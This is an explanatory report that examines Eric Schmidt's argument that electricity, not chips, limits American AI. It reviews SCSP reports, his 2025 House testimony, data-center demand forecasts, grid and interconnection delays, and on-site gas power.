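# Eric Schmidt's warnings that US electricity supply limits American AI

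## Schmidt, the Special Competitive Studies Project and the origins of the warning

Eric Schmidt, the chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, has argued since 2024 that the United States will run short of electricity for artificial intelligence (AI) before it runs short of chips or money. He says China faces no such shortage and could therefore take the lead in a technology that he expects to decide the balance of power between the two countries. "Our energy system will become the Achilles heel of our AI ambitions," he told a House committee in April 2025, and he repeated the line eleven months later in *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (Schmidt, 2026). In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his view that AI's natural limit is electricity, not the supply of chips. Economists would say that Schmidt sees electricity as the binding constraint on American AI, meaning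 that only more electricity would raise output.

Schmidt stayed at Google as executive chairman and then as technical adviser, and moved from there into national security policy. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress set up to advise it and the President. When the commission's mandate ended in October 2021, he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit policy organization in the Washington area, which he still chairs. SCSP says it continues the commission's work but covers more technologies and concerns beyond national security. According to SCSP, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger suggested modeling it on a study group that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Kissinger led, whose reports shaped both parties' presidential campaigns in 1960. SCSP exists to help the United States win a technological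 competition with China by 2030, and it began covering electricity in its reports as a means to that end.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

The dispute involves figures in both gigawatts and terawatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity supply or use, and one large American nuclear reactor supplies about 1 GW. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity. Supplying 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) produces 8.76 TWh.

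A data center's capacity is the most power it can draw. Its average draw is lower because some machines stand idle and cooling needs vary with the weather. The load factor is the average draw divided by the capacity. A 1 GW data center with a load factor of 80 percent uses about 7 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh if it ran at full capacity all year.

*How Bad Will the AI Power Crunch Be?*, a 2024 SCSP newsletter by Garicano, Badger and Furst, converts between energy and capacity inconsistently. It equates a forecast of 93 TWh a year with "a bit over 10 GW" of capacity, which is correct only if every machine runs at full power all year. The next paragraph equates 56 GW with roughly 400 TWh, which implies a load factor of about 82 percent. At that load factor, 93 TWh would require 13 GW.

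### From clean energy to the power crunch

SCSP's first large statement on energy had little to do with AI. Bain, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *National Action Plan for U.S. Leadership in Next-Generation Energy*, which came out that February with a letter from Schmidt at the front, started from China's hold on clean energy. China had 80 percent of the world's solar manufacturing capacity, made 77 percent of its batteries and held 85 percent of the capacity to process critical minerals. The authors doubted that the United States could simply catch up, and proposed to offset the Chinese lead with three "moonshots":

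- solar power stations in orbit that beam electricity to the ground, with a 50-kilowatt demonstration by 2030 and 35 GW by 2050;
- several pilot plants for nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, delivering electricity to the grid by 2030;
- storage that can discharge for ten hours or more, at a tenth of its 2020 cost by 2030.

Five other groups of recommendations covered training workers, organizing federal research, securing minerals, speeding up permits and finance, and modernizing the grid. Bain and colleagues discussed AI's own electricity use in a one-page sidebar, citing an estimate that AI servers could use up to 134 TWh a year by 2027. They judged that meeting this demand was "no different" from meeting any other.

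Seven months later SCSP no longer thought so. In the newsletter, before SCSP's AI + Energy Summit on 26 September 2024, Garicano and colleagues compared the available forecasts, which differed widely. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission expected American data centers to need 35 GW in 2030. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that tracked construction through property records and satellite images, expected 83 GW by 2028. Garicano and colleagues acknowledged the uncertainty and cited a popular 1999 article that predicted the internet would soon use more than half of all electricity, though it used only about 2 percent.

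Its own estimate is weaker. Garicano and colleagues calculated that if each of 1.7 million American software engineers used five AI agents, the agents would consume 536 TWh a year, and they called this scenario a plausible lower bound. The calculation assumes that every agent handles 30 queries a minute around the clock, or 43,200 a day, but the main text gives a figure of hundreds a day. At 500 a day, the same calculation gives about 6 TWh a year.

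After the summit, SCSP published its *Memo to the President on AI & Energy*, which summarized the day in 12 ideas. SCSP wrote that AI equipment uses 13 times as much energy per cabinet as ordinary computing, that the country probably needs a "Grid New Deal" comparable to the interstate highways, and that AI could make existing power systems run better before anyone builds new ones. It also wanted to rewrite nuclear rules from the 1970s and saw technology companies' demand as a chance to speed up the move to clean power. For the long term, it looked to fusion and advanced geothermal energy, and asked for regulation with a "moonshot mentality" to match. Finally, it proposed that the national laboratories work more like startup incubators and that the government pay for early, risky research that private investors avoid.

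The remaining three concern foreign competition and the workforce. Schmidt had told the summit that only six or seven clusters in the world held more than 100,000 AI chips, so the location of the next ones would be important. SCSP added that the United States needed to respond to Chinese spending on fusion and advanced nuclear power and to retrain workers.

Schmidt was blunter about the climate than his organization was. Ten days after the summit, Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024) quoted him as saying that "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway", and that AI should be used to find ways to cut emissions. TechSpot worded the quotation slightly differently ("we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway"). Elsayed-Ali (2025), in a commentary for Project Syndicate, agreed that AI could help to meet climate targets but wanted policies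 that also limit its environmental harm. A weakness of Schmidt's wager is that the emissions come first, and the inventions meant to make up for them may come late or not at all.

In late 2024, Project Syndicate published Schmidt's fullest written case of that year, *We need energy for AI, and AI for energy*, which omits the remark. In it, Schmidt warns that if electricity demand outstrips supply, AI's development "will be strangled". He gives the same figures as SCSP's newsletter, in which AI's electricity use would rise from 4 TWh in 2023 to 93 TWh in 2030, and might reach that level as early as 2025. He then argues that by the time data centers' needs double, the country's energy supply "should have at least doubled, too". That does not follow, because he put data centers at roughly 3 percent of American electricity consumption, so doubling their use would raise the total by only about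 3 percent if all other use stayed the same.

The remedies in the essay do not depend on that slip. At home, Schmidt asked for faster permits for transmission lines, the restart of closed nuclear plants, a new generation of smaller reactors, and investment in fusion. He also looked abroad, which SCSP's papers on energy seldom do. The Gulf states have cheap and reliable power, but a data center there might expose its contents to hostile intelligence services or help others evade export controls. Europe is safe but too expensive, which left Japan, with more than 20 GW of idle nuclear capacity, and Canada, with its hydropower. The second half of the title refers to energy savings that AI might find. Schmidt's main example was Google's DeepMind, which had cut the energy used to cool data centers by up to 40 percent. The essay does not include a comparison with China, which became a prominent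 part of the warning the following spring.

SCSP's *Fortifying American Energy Dominance in the Age of AI* followed in December 2024. It lists five obstacles: too little supply, slow regulation, an aging grid, a fragmented energy sector and foreign competition. For the first two years, SCSP recommended strict deadlines for environmental reviews and permits, digital applications, and clear rules for new kinds of power plant. It also recommended better protection of the grid against cyberattack and sabotage, sensors and AI-based management to get more out of existing lines, and tax credits and loan guarantees to attract private money. For years two to five, it recommended research funding for advanced reactors, fusion, geothermal energy and storage, along with measures on critical minerals. It scheduled new long-distance transmission lines for year five and beyond. SCSP gave no cost estimate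 or gigawatt target for the program, so a reader cannot tell how much of the expected shortage it would close.

SCSP had also changed its tone on fossil fuels since February, when it wrote that clean energy would eventually supplant them. It now wanted oil and natural gas in the mix for the long term, under a title that borrowed a slogan from Donald Trump, who had won the presidential election a month before. In April 2025 Schmidt likewise asked Congress for "energy in all forms, renewable, nonrenewable, whatever".

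### Fusion, small reactors and on-site power

In 2025 SCSP's energy work narrowed to fusion. SCSP had launched a fusion commission in the fall of 2024, with 13 members according to Nuclear News' *Bipartisan commission report urges national fusion strategy* (2025). Senators James Risch, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, chaired it with SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari. Its members included the chief executives of Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, two companies that stand to gain from public spending on fusion.

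The commission's preliminary report of February 2025 set a goal of starting work on the world's first commercial fusion plant within the decade. In the final report that October, SCSP (2025) called for work to begin on more than one demonstration plant by the end of 2028. It asked for $10 billion, an executive order making fusion a national security priority, and a single official at the Department of Energy to lead the effort. The new target was more ambitious than February's, as SCSP presented it, but less ambitious than the 2024 plan, in which Bain and colleagues wanted several plants feeding the grid by 2030. A plant started in 2028 is unlikely to be supplying power by then.

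The caution about fusion stems partly from how little energy the reactions yield. In 2025 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got more than four times as much energy out of a fusion reaction as the lasers delivered to it, but SCSP estimates that most companies will probably need a ratio of 30 or more. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, expected commercial fusion electricity in eight to fifteen years. SCSP's *Fusion Frontiers* ranks the supply of enriched lithium-6, from which fusion plants would breed part of their fuel, as the top risk, because in 1963 the United States banned the method it had traditionally used to produce it.

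Schmidt, who has invested in fusion, told Congress that it was "not going to arrive soon enough for the need". SCSP's work on fusion, its biggest energy project since he began his warnings, therefore does little for the shortage he warns about, which falls in the years to 2030. According to *Powering U.S. Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the government created a separate Office of Fusion but raised the fusion research budget for 2026 by only 2 percent, to $806 million.

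In 2026 SCSP focused more on robotics and quantum computing. It returned to electricity in October with an assessment of small modular reactors, which are compact nuclear plants that manufacturers hope to build in series. SCSP found that the United States led in innovation, while China led in industrial capacity, talent, and building and running the reactors.

In 2025 Schmidt had asked the government for more electricity, but in a March 2026 piece he urged technology companies to put data centers next to their own power plants (on-site power) so that households would not pay for AI through their electricity bills. He signed the piece as co-founder and chairman of Bolt, which develops data center sites with their own energy supply. He was therefore recommending his own company's line of business, though his reasoning may still be sound.

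### How the House hearing came about

Schmidt's warning reached Congress through *Genesis*, a book on AI and its consequences that he wrote with Kissinger, who died before it was published. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, heard Schmidt present the book at the Library of Congress and came away convinced that all of Congress should hear him. Guthrie recounted this when he opened the committee's hearing of 9 April 2025, recorded in the committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). Such hearings usually take place in a subcommittee, but Guthrie convened the full committee because, he said, AI touched everything in its jurisdiction.

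Before any witness had spoken, Guthrie (2025), the chairman, summed up Schmidt's message in *Opening Statement* as "the U.S. versus China". He thought the outcome was as important as the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency. He said people in the industry had told him that the country had the brains and the capital but needed energy and the right regulation, which is most of Schmidt's claim.

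Schmidt testified first, ahead of Manish Bhatia of the memory chip maker Micron, former deputy secretary of energy David Turk, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. The senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, did not dispute that data centers would need more electricity. He wanted to be sure families would not pay for it and asked for "a better understanding of just how much energy demand will increase".

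## How much power Schmidt says AI needs, and how the figures hold up

Schmidt told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that "people are planning 10 gigawatt data centers", according to the committee's record. The estimate he considered most likely was that data centers would require "an additional 29 gigawatts" by 2027 and "67 more gigawatts by 2030". He did not name a source for this estimate at the hearing.

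Schmidt's prepared text, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), contains neither number. It mentions only single sites of 1 to 5 GW, "even up to 10", and a future of computing that would need "potentially 100x more energy". He did not give a baseline or a date for that increase. He cannot have meant all data centers, because they already used over 4 percent of American electricity, and a hundred times that would be more than four times the national total. The multiple is more plausible for AI alone. SCSP had put AI's use at 4 TWh in 2023, and a hundred times that is 400 TWh, or roughly 9 percent of what the country generates.

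He may also have been thinking of computation. At the same hearing, Representative Robert Latta paraphrased the head of the chip maker Nvidia as saying that AI now needed 100 times more computation. Energy use rises more slowly than computation, because each generation of chips does the same work with less power, as Bhatia pointed out.

"67 more gigawatts" can mean 67 GW in total by 2030, including the first 29, or 67 GW on top of the 29, for a total of 96. Schmidt's later exchange with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez supports the 96 GW reading. He told her that America needed "90 gigawatts in the next 3 to 5 years", about as much as all its nuclear plants supply, and called the scale of building "insane". Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) inserted "an additional" before the 90, and Ocasio-Cortez also understood the 90 GW as additional. By July 2025 he was citing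 92 GW.

Schmidt's figures may come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), whose paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* the committee included in the hearing record. The Hitachi Research Institute quotes CSIS modeling in which AI data centers grow from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW by 2030. That 80 GW increase is close to Schmidt's total but does not match it, and it excludes non-AI data centers. The origin of the 29 GW and 67 GW figures remains unclear, and Schmidt did not say whether they referred to capacity or average draw.

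The 10 GW sites were plans, and very large ones compared with other projects discussed at the hearing. Representative John Joyce described a 4.5 GW gas plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania, that would be among the largest power stations in the country. Representative Troy Balderson said that data centers in central Ohio, where Google, Amazon and Meta all have sites, would together need 5 GW by 2030. One 10 GW data center would use twice as much power as all of those combined.

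### "3 percent to 99 percent"

Between mentioning the 10 GW sites and giving the national estimate, Schmidt said many people thought the industry's share of demand would go "from 3 percent to 99 percent of total generation". News outlets repeated the 99 percent figure, and some described it as a share of the world's electricity.

It cannot be right if his gigawatt estimate is even roughly right. American power plants generate about 4,300 TWh a year, which is an average of 491 GW. The conversions are as follows:

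| Case | Electricity per year | Average draw | Share of 4,300 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 GW running without pause | 841 TWh | 96 GW | 20% |
| 96 GW at a load factor of 60 percent | 505 TWh | 58 GW | 12% |
| A rise from 3 to 9 percent | 258 TWh | 29 GW | 6% |
| A rise from 3 to 99 percent | 4,128 TWh | 471 GW | 96% |

Raising AI's share of electricity generation to 99 percent would take almost five times as much power as Schmidt's own estimate, and would leave 1 percent for all homes, factories and hospitals combined. If those users kept using as much electricity as they do now, total generation would have to grow nearly a hundredfold.

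He probably meant 9 percent. Later that day, Representative Rick Allen cited a figure of "upwards of 9 percent" by about 2030 to Schmidt, who did not question it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, had also estimated in 2024 that data centers could use as much as 9 percent by 2030, according to The Well News' *Study Finds Data Center Electricity Use Could Double by 2030*. The starting point fits too, since Schmidt's essay for Project Syndicate had put data centers at roughly 3 percent.

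A slip of the tongue is more likely than a printing error, because *Transcript* (Iyer, 2025), Tech Policy Press's version of the hearing, also has 99. Schmidt may have said "nine" twice.

Even 9 percent is hard to reconcile with the gigawatt estimate. It implies 29 GW of extra average draw, so the 96 GW of new capacity would run at less than a third of its maximum on average. If it ran at 60 percent, data centers would use about 13 percent of total electricity, with their added demand included in the total. Schmidt seems to have combined figures from separate forecasts.

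### What the forecasters measure

Turk gave the committee what he called the best numbers he had found. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California, estimated that data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. Schmidt's April 2025 estimate of about 13 percent for 2030 was on the high side but not far from the laboratory's range.

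Forecasters have since raised their figures. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent today. That range is 60 percent higher than in its earlier scenarios, and its low end, 9 percent, was a high estimate in 2024.

In May 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that US data center power demand would rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. According to the American Public Power Association, the bank's analysts reached the 2027 figure by expecting capacity of about 95 GW by the end of that year and assuming that data centers would use 70 percent of it. The bank also estimates that data centers account for 4.1 percent of peak summer demand in 2025 and 8.5 percent in 2027. The same 31 GW is a larger share of average American generation, about 6 percent, because other customers use far less power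 on average than on hot afternoons.

The largest numbers come from 451 Research, a part of S&P Global, which counts the grid power supplied to the biggest cloud companies' sites, leased data centers, and cryptocurrency mines. It raised its forecast for 2030 twice in under a year, from 117.1 GW in June 2025 to 134.4 GW that September (S&P Global, 2025) and 183.2 GW by April 2026 (S&P Global, 2026).

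These gigawatt figures are closer to capacity than to average draw. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives the same group's base forecast as annual energy use, with 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030. Together with the gigawatt figures from June 2025, those amounts imply a load factor of about 71 percent in both years, close to Goldman's assumption.

Converting the forecasts to average power draw makes them comparable. The shares in the table below are based on today's generation, so they understate the gigawatts if total generation grows. Schmidt's row adds his 96 GW, at a load factor of 60 to 70 percent, to what data centers used in 2023.

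| Forecast | Year | As published | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley, cited by Turk | 2028 | 6.7 to 12% of electricity | 33 to 59 GW |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | 2027 | 66 GW | 66 GW |
| EPRI, 2026 | 2030 | 9 to 17% of electricity | 44 to 84 GW |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | 2030 | 96 GW more | about 80 to 90 GW |
| S&P Global, base forecast | 2030 | 728 TWh | 83 GW |
| S&P Global, April 2026 | 2030 | 183.2 GW | about 130 GW |

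Schmidt's estimate is at or slightly above the top of EPRI's range and well below 451 Research's latest estimate. By 451's count, data centers drew 50.5 GW at the end of 2024, so another 96 GW would bring them to about 147 GW in 2030. That total is above the group's forecasts from June and September 2025 but below its forecast from April 2026.

Much of the remaining spread comes from disagreement about how much electricity data centers use now, because a forecast that starts from a higher figure will end higher. Two serious estimates of current use differ by a factor of nearly two. EPRI's 4 to 5 percent is roughly 170 to 215 TWh a year, whereas the 366 TWh from 451 Research is 8.5 percent of generation. Cryptocurrency mines cannot explain all of that gap, because EPRI also names cryptocurrency among the causes of growth, and 451 Research leaves out data centers that companies run for themselves.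 Different base years probably account for some of it.

*Powering Data* (Prasad, Kim and Wagner, 2026) charts the International Energy Agency's base case, in which the world's data centers use 945 TWh in 2030, and puts the United States and China together at about 70 percent of consumption. The two countries would then use about 660 TWh, less than 451 Research's base forecast for the United States alone.

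### Whether the forecasts are inflated

Utilities expect still more growth, and their forecasts are the easiest to doubt. The consultancy Grid Strategies totals the forecasts they submit to the federal regulator. Its total for expected five-year growth in peak demand rose from 23 GW in 2022 to 128 GW in 2024, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Data centers drive up projected electricity growth in the U.S.* Bhatia quoted an estimate of 128 GW to the committee. The next total was 166 GW of growth by 2030, fifteen times New York City's peak demand. Jeff St. John, who reported it for Canary Media, called the demand "potentially unrealizable". These totals cover all customers, although data centers account for most of the latest one.

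The utilities' numbers may be too high because of how they learn about new data centers. A developer can ask several utilities for power and choose whichever answers first, so each utility may count the same project. Asking also costs little compared with building, so developers ask before they have tenants or chips, and some never get them. A utility that earns a return on what it builds has little reason to question these requests.

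Some of what the committee heard fits this account. Representative August Pfluger said the Texas grid operator expected peak demand to rise from 80 or 85 GW to 150 GW within four or five years. That increase in Texas alone would about equal what Schmidt expected data centers to add nationwide between 2027 and 2030. Representative Jennifer McClellan said Microsoft had just backed away from plans for three data centers in Ohio. Balderson's 5 GW for central Ohio is firmer than most such figures because it is based on signed agreements.

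EPRI tries to account for speculative requests by discounting projects according to how far along they are. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* explains that EPRI's lowest scenario assumes most data centers now under construction are running by 2030, along with only a quarter of those in advanced planning. This is a good test of the objection because speculative requests are mostly for projects that nobody has begun to build. Even after EPRI excludes three-quarters of the advanced plans, data centers' share of US electricity still doubles.

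The forecasts could also be too high if AI becomes more efficient. Ocasio-Cortez recalled that gas prices fell 8 percent after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that used 50 to 75 percent less energy. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* argues instead that cheaper AI creates new uses, which leads companies to build more. Schmidt pointed to one such use, reasoning systems that go back and forth over a problem thousands of times where a chatbot answers once. EPRI says only that efficiency may not fully offset demand in the near term. More efficient servers would have to spread very quickly to make much difference before 2028.

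Growth so far supports the forecasters more than their critics. Grid power supplied to data centers rose by 25 percent in 2025 to about 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global. In June of that year, 451 Research had expected only 58 GW. Duplicate requests cannot inflate the 64.4 GW figure, because it counts power that utilities delivered. But the June forecast looked only six months ahead, when most of the data centers were already under construction, so the result is much weaker evidence for forecasts of 2030.

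Schmidt's figures are harder to reconcile with the pace of construction. According to Goldman data reported by the American Public Power Association, developers added 6.4 GW of data center capacity in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025. One of Schmidt's 10 GW sites would exceed what the whole country added in either year. Developers have scheduled 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027, more than four times the 2025 total, though some of that will surely be delayed.

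If 2026 goes to plan, developers will have added 22 GW since the start of 2025 and will need only 7 GW more in 2027 to reach Schmidt's figure of 29 GW. Adding the other 67 GW would require more than 22 GW a year from 2028 to 2030, over two and a half times the pace of 2025. Developers may want that much power and be unable to get it, so a shortfall would not prove that the demand did not exist.

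## Why new supply is slow, and whether electricity is what limits US AI

A developer who wants grid power for a data center asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, gives a date, and orders whatever equipment it lacks. The date often slips. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move delivery to 2029 because they cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. CSIS reported in March 2025 that the wait in Northern Virginia could reach seven years. Utilities are also out of practice, because American electricity demand grew little for about 25 years, according to the consultant Rob Gramlich in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

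### Where power plants lose time

If the region has no generation to spare, a developer must also build a power plant and enter it in the interconnection queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) sets out the steps. The grid operator simulates how the plant would change power flows at peak demand and estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer either accepts that cost or drops out. If the developer accepts, the operator designs the physical connection and presents another bill. Once the developer signs, the utility starts to build. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months.

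Speculative requests clog this queue too, and developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. When one project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it. One restudy raised a wind farm's bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) puts the median wait from grid connection request to operation at 55 months for plants finished in 2024, up from 22 months in 2008. The wait has since begun to shorten, from a median of 5.5 years for plants finished in 2025 to 4.8 years for those finished in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Grid operators now study projects in groups and demand larger deposits, and developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025, according to the American Public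 Power Association.

Texas is faster, with an average of 2.9 years according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, though that figure only covers the time up to the start of construction. Texas lets a plant connect before the utility has finished upgrading the lines, as long as the plant shuts off when the lines are full. Other regions offer the same option, but most developers decline it because they would lose the payments plants earn for being available at peak demand.

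Many projects fail after they leave the queue. In PJM, the grid that stretches from Chicago to New Jersey, about 57 GW of projects have cleared their studies. Yet Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements have fallen through since 2020, largely because permits were refused, equipment was late or financing never closed. Permits caused 29 percent of the changes to project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains caused 23 percent.

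The wait for a gas turbine has also grown, from about 18 months to three or four years, so a gas plant that once took two years now takes at least four. GE Vernova (2026), an American manufacturer, reported in July that it had 116 GW of turbines under contract worldwide and had shipped 3 GW in the quarter. It plans to build at a rate of 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Even at those rates, it would need until about the end of 2030 to fulfill its existing contracts, which fits the 2031 deliveries that Jaffe (2026) reports. But more than half of the 116 GW is reservations, and some buyers may drop out. Siemens Energy, a German rival, has sold its output until fiscal 2028, according to S&P Global.

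Schmidt blamed transmission above all. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that it takes "on average, 18 years" to put power lines in place, but gave no source. The closest support at the hearing came from Representative Kim Schrier, who described a line between Oregon and Idaho that had stalled for almost 21 years, but one extreme case doesn't establish an average. Developers in a survey cited by Works in Progress did name transmission construction as the top cause of project delays. If 18 years were typical, a line begun in 2025 would open in 2043, well after the shortage Schmidt expects by 2030.

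Nuclear reactors are also slow to add. Schmidt told the committee that the "fast" approval time for a small modular reactor is 12 years and that none was in use in America. That July, he said the country had built two large reactors in 30 years and had essentially none under construction. Restarting a closed plant takes less time. Microsoft's deal to reopen Three Mile Island aims for 2028, according to *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail* (Smith, 2025), but a restart of that kind adds only about 1 GW.

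### Schmidt's remedies and Turk's

Schmidt wanted to respond to these delays by building everything at once. He expected most new power to come from renewables and natural gas, with much of the gas power coming from plants that run only at peak demand. He also expected gas to replace coal, and fusion to replace gas in about 15 years. He wanted much faster permits for reactors and federal preemption of the state and local rules that slow transmission.

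Only part of that list can help by 2030. At current waiting times, a gas plant ordered on the day he testified would start running in 2029 at the earliest. By his figure, a small reactor proposed that day would win approval in 2037. Preemption would have to cut the 18 years he cited by more than two-thirds to help by 2030.

When asked how this fitted with climate change, Schmidt repeated his view that AI would help solve the problem through new materials and energy sources. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) agrees that AI might cut emissions. But many of the likely savings come from older kinds of machine learning that manage heating or the grid, which do not need the giant data centers Schmidt wants to power. The nonrenewable share of data centers' electricity has risen from roughly 60 percent in 2020 to 65 percent in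 2026, compared with 57 percent for the grid as a whole.

Turk, the former deputy energy secretary, also wanted more of every source, but he put speed first. He said renewables and storage were the quickest and cheapest power to add and would make up 93 percent of new capacity in 2025. He therefore urged Congress to keep the tax credits for clean electricity, since repealing two of them would delay new supply and cost the average household $140 to $220 a year. He called tariffs the worst policy he could think of for anyone who wanted power for AI quickly, because they raise the price of equipment and make investors wait. Schmidt agreed with him about renewables, saying it made "no sense" to shut them down. Representative Gary Palmer disagreed, saying renewables need new transmission lines, which the country had no time to build. He preferred to put small reactors at closed coal and gas plants,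 where the lines already exist.

Turk's 93 percent is a share of capacity, which overstates how much renewables help when supply is tightest. Grid planners rate each plant by how far they can rely on it at those times. Solar panels in one region all produce power during the same hours, so each new solar farm adds less dependable capacity than the last. Four-hour batteries stop adding much once the grid has enough of them to cover four-hour shortages. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect solar and storage each to add more than 20 GW a year, yet they count only about 15 GW a year of dependable new capacity from all sources combined. Turk was right about speed, but a data center that must run through every winter evening needs more than the power he described.

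Policy has since moved against his advice. Krugman writes in *AI Is Power-Hungry* that the Trump administration has eliminated many of the Biden-era subsidies for green energy and has tried to block solar and wind projects. Krugman is a harsh critic of the administration, but the queue has also shifted toward gas. In the first half of 2026, gas projects in the queue grew 23 percent to 305 GW, while solar fell about 5 percent to 682 GW and offshore wind fell 58 percent to 7 GW. The purge of old requests may explain some of the decline. The queue still holds more than twice as much solar as gas, though gas projects are more likely to be completed.

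### Electricity or chips

In July 2025 Schmidt said that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips". If he is right, finished chips should be sitting in storage for lack of power, but if chips are scarcer than power, buildings with power should be standing empty. In March 2025, CSIS reported that some firms could not power chips they already owned. Companies have little reason to advertise idle chips or empty buildings, and the public evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect.

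In his March 2026 op-ed, Schmidt cited an analysis of nearly 800 projects, according to which up to half of the data center capacity due that year would probably be late. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute this claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* and trace it to a Bloomberg article of 1 April, but Schmidt had published it nearly four weeks earlier. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, expects the US to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, by contrast, told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60 percent of projects would take longer than the one or two years companies hope for. Neither forecast shows whether electricity is the limit, because a late building may be short of power, transformers, workers or permits, and Schmidt himself called the reasons "varied".

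Companies' spending on power is better evidence. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generation to run AI, about 20 GW of it ordered in the second quarter of 2026. Buyers accept equipment that costs twice as much or wastes more fuel if it arrives sooner. They would have no reason to pay this premium without chips to run, so the orders suggest they expect power to arrive later than chips. SemiAnalysis, which published the count, sells data to this industry and has promoted on-site gas for a year, but says it excludes announcements without firm orders.

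The same spending is also the best argument against a "natural limit". Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for an off-grid 1 GW data center at about $5 billion, and estimate that 1 GW of computing can earn up to $100 billion a year. At that rate, less than three weeks of revenue would cover the cost of the plant. The revenue figure looks like a best case, but even at $10 billion a year, six months of revenue would be enough, while the grid connection the plant replaces can take years.

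OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 GW and cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress. Building its own power plant would cost about $6 billion, less than a sixth as much.

In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers called power "less of a bottleneck than you think" in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Ostrovsky explains that energy costs little compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power too. Ostrovsky also says American supply will "probably" keep up. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* likewise finds that planned generation looks sufficient on paper, though data centers may take nearly half of it and leave thin margins for everyone else.

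Electricity therefore limits how soon American companies can switch on their chips much more than how many they can eventually run. Schmidt's claim holds for the next few years, but it is too strong as a statement about AI's "natural" limit, because companies can pay to avoid much of the delay.

### Ways around the grid

On-site power has so far delivered much less than companies have ordered. Holbrook and colleagues expect it to run about 3 GW of American data centers by the end of 2026, or 4 percent of the 75 GW on order. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that it will supply well over half of new data centers from 2028. The turbine backlog is less of an obstacle than it appears, because buyers have turned to smaller gas engines and fuel cells. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI is about to open a campus in Shackelford County,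 Texas, with more than five hundred gas engines. The engines can generate over 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of computing, which leaves room for cooling and breakdowns.

Elon Musk's company xAI showed both the speed and the drawbacks of this route. Its Memphis data center could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods, as Ostrovsky recounts. For its next site, xAI put the power plant across the state line in Mississippi, where "temporary" turbines could run for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. Elsewhere, an air permit can take a year or more, even in the fastest states. Late pipelines, scarce labor and wary lenders have held up other projects, and some turbines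 are already for sale again because the projects that ordered them failed.

Data centers could get around the grid's limits more cheaply by using less power when demand peaks. Operators size the grid for a few hours of extreme demand, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky repeats an estimate that the existing grid could serve another 76 GW if data centers cut their annual use by 0.25 percent, all of it at peak times. That estimate matches one by researchers at Duke University. The cut equals about 22 hours of full shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. The 76 GW is about four-fifths of the new capacity that Schmidt wanted by 2030.

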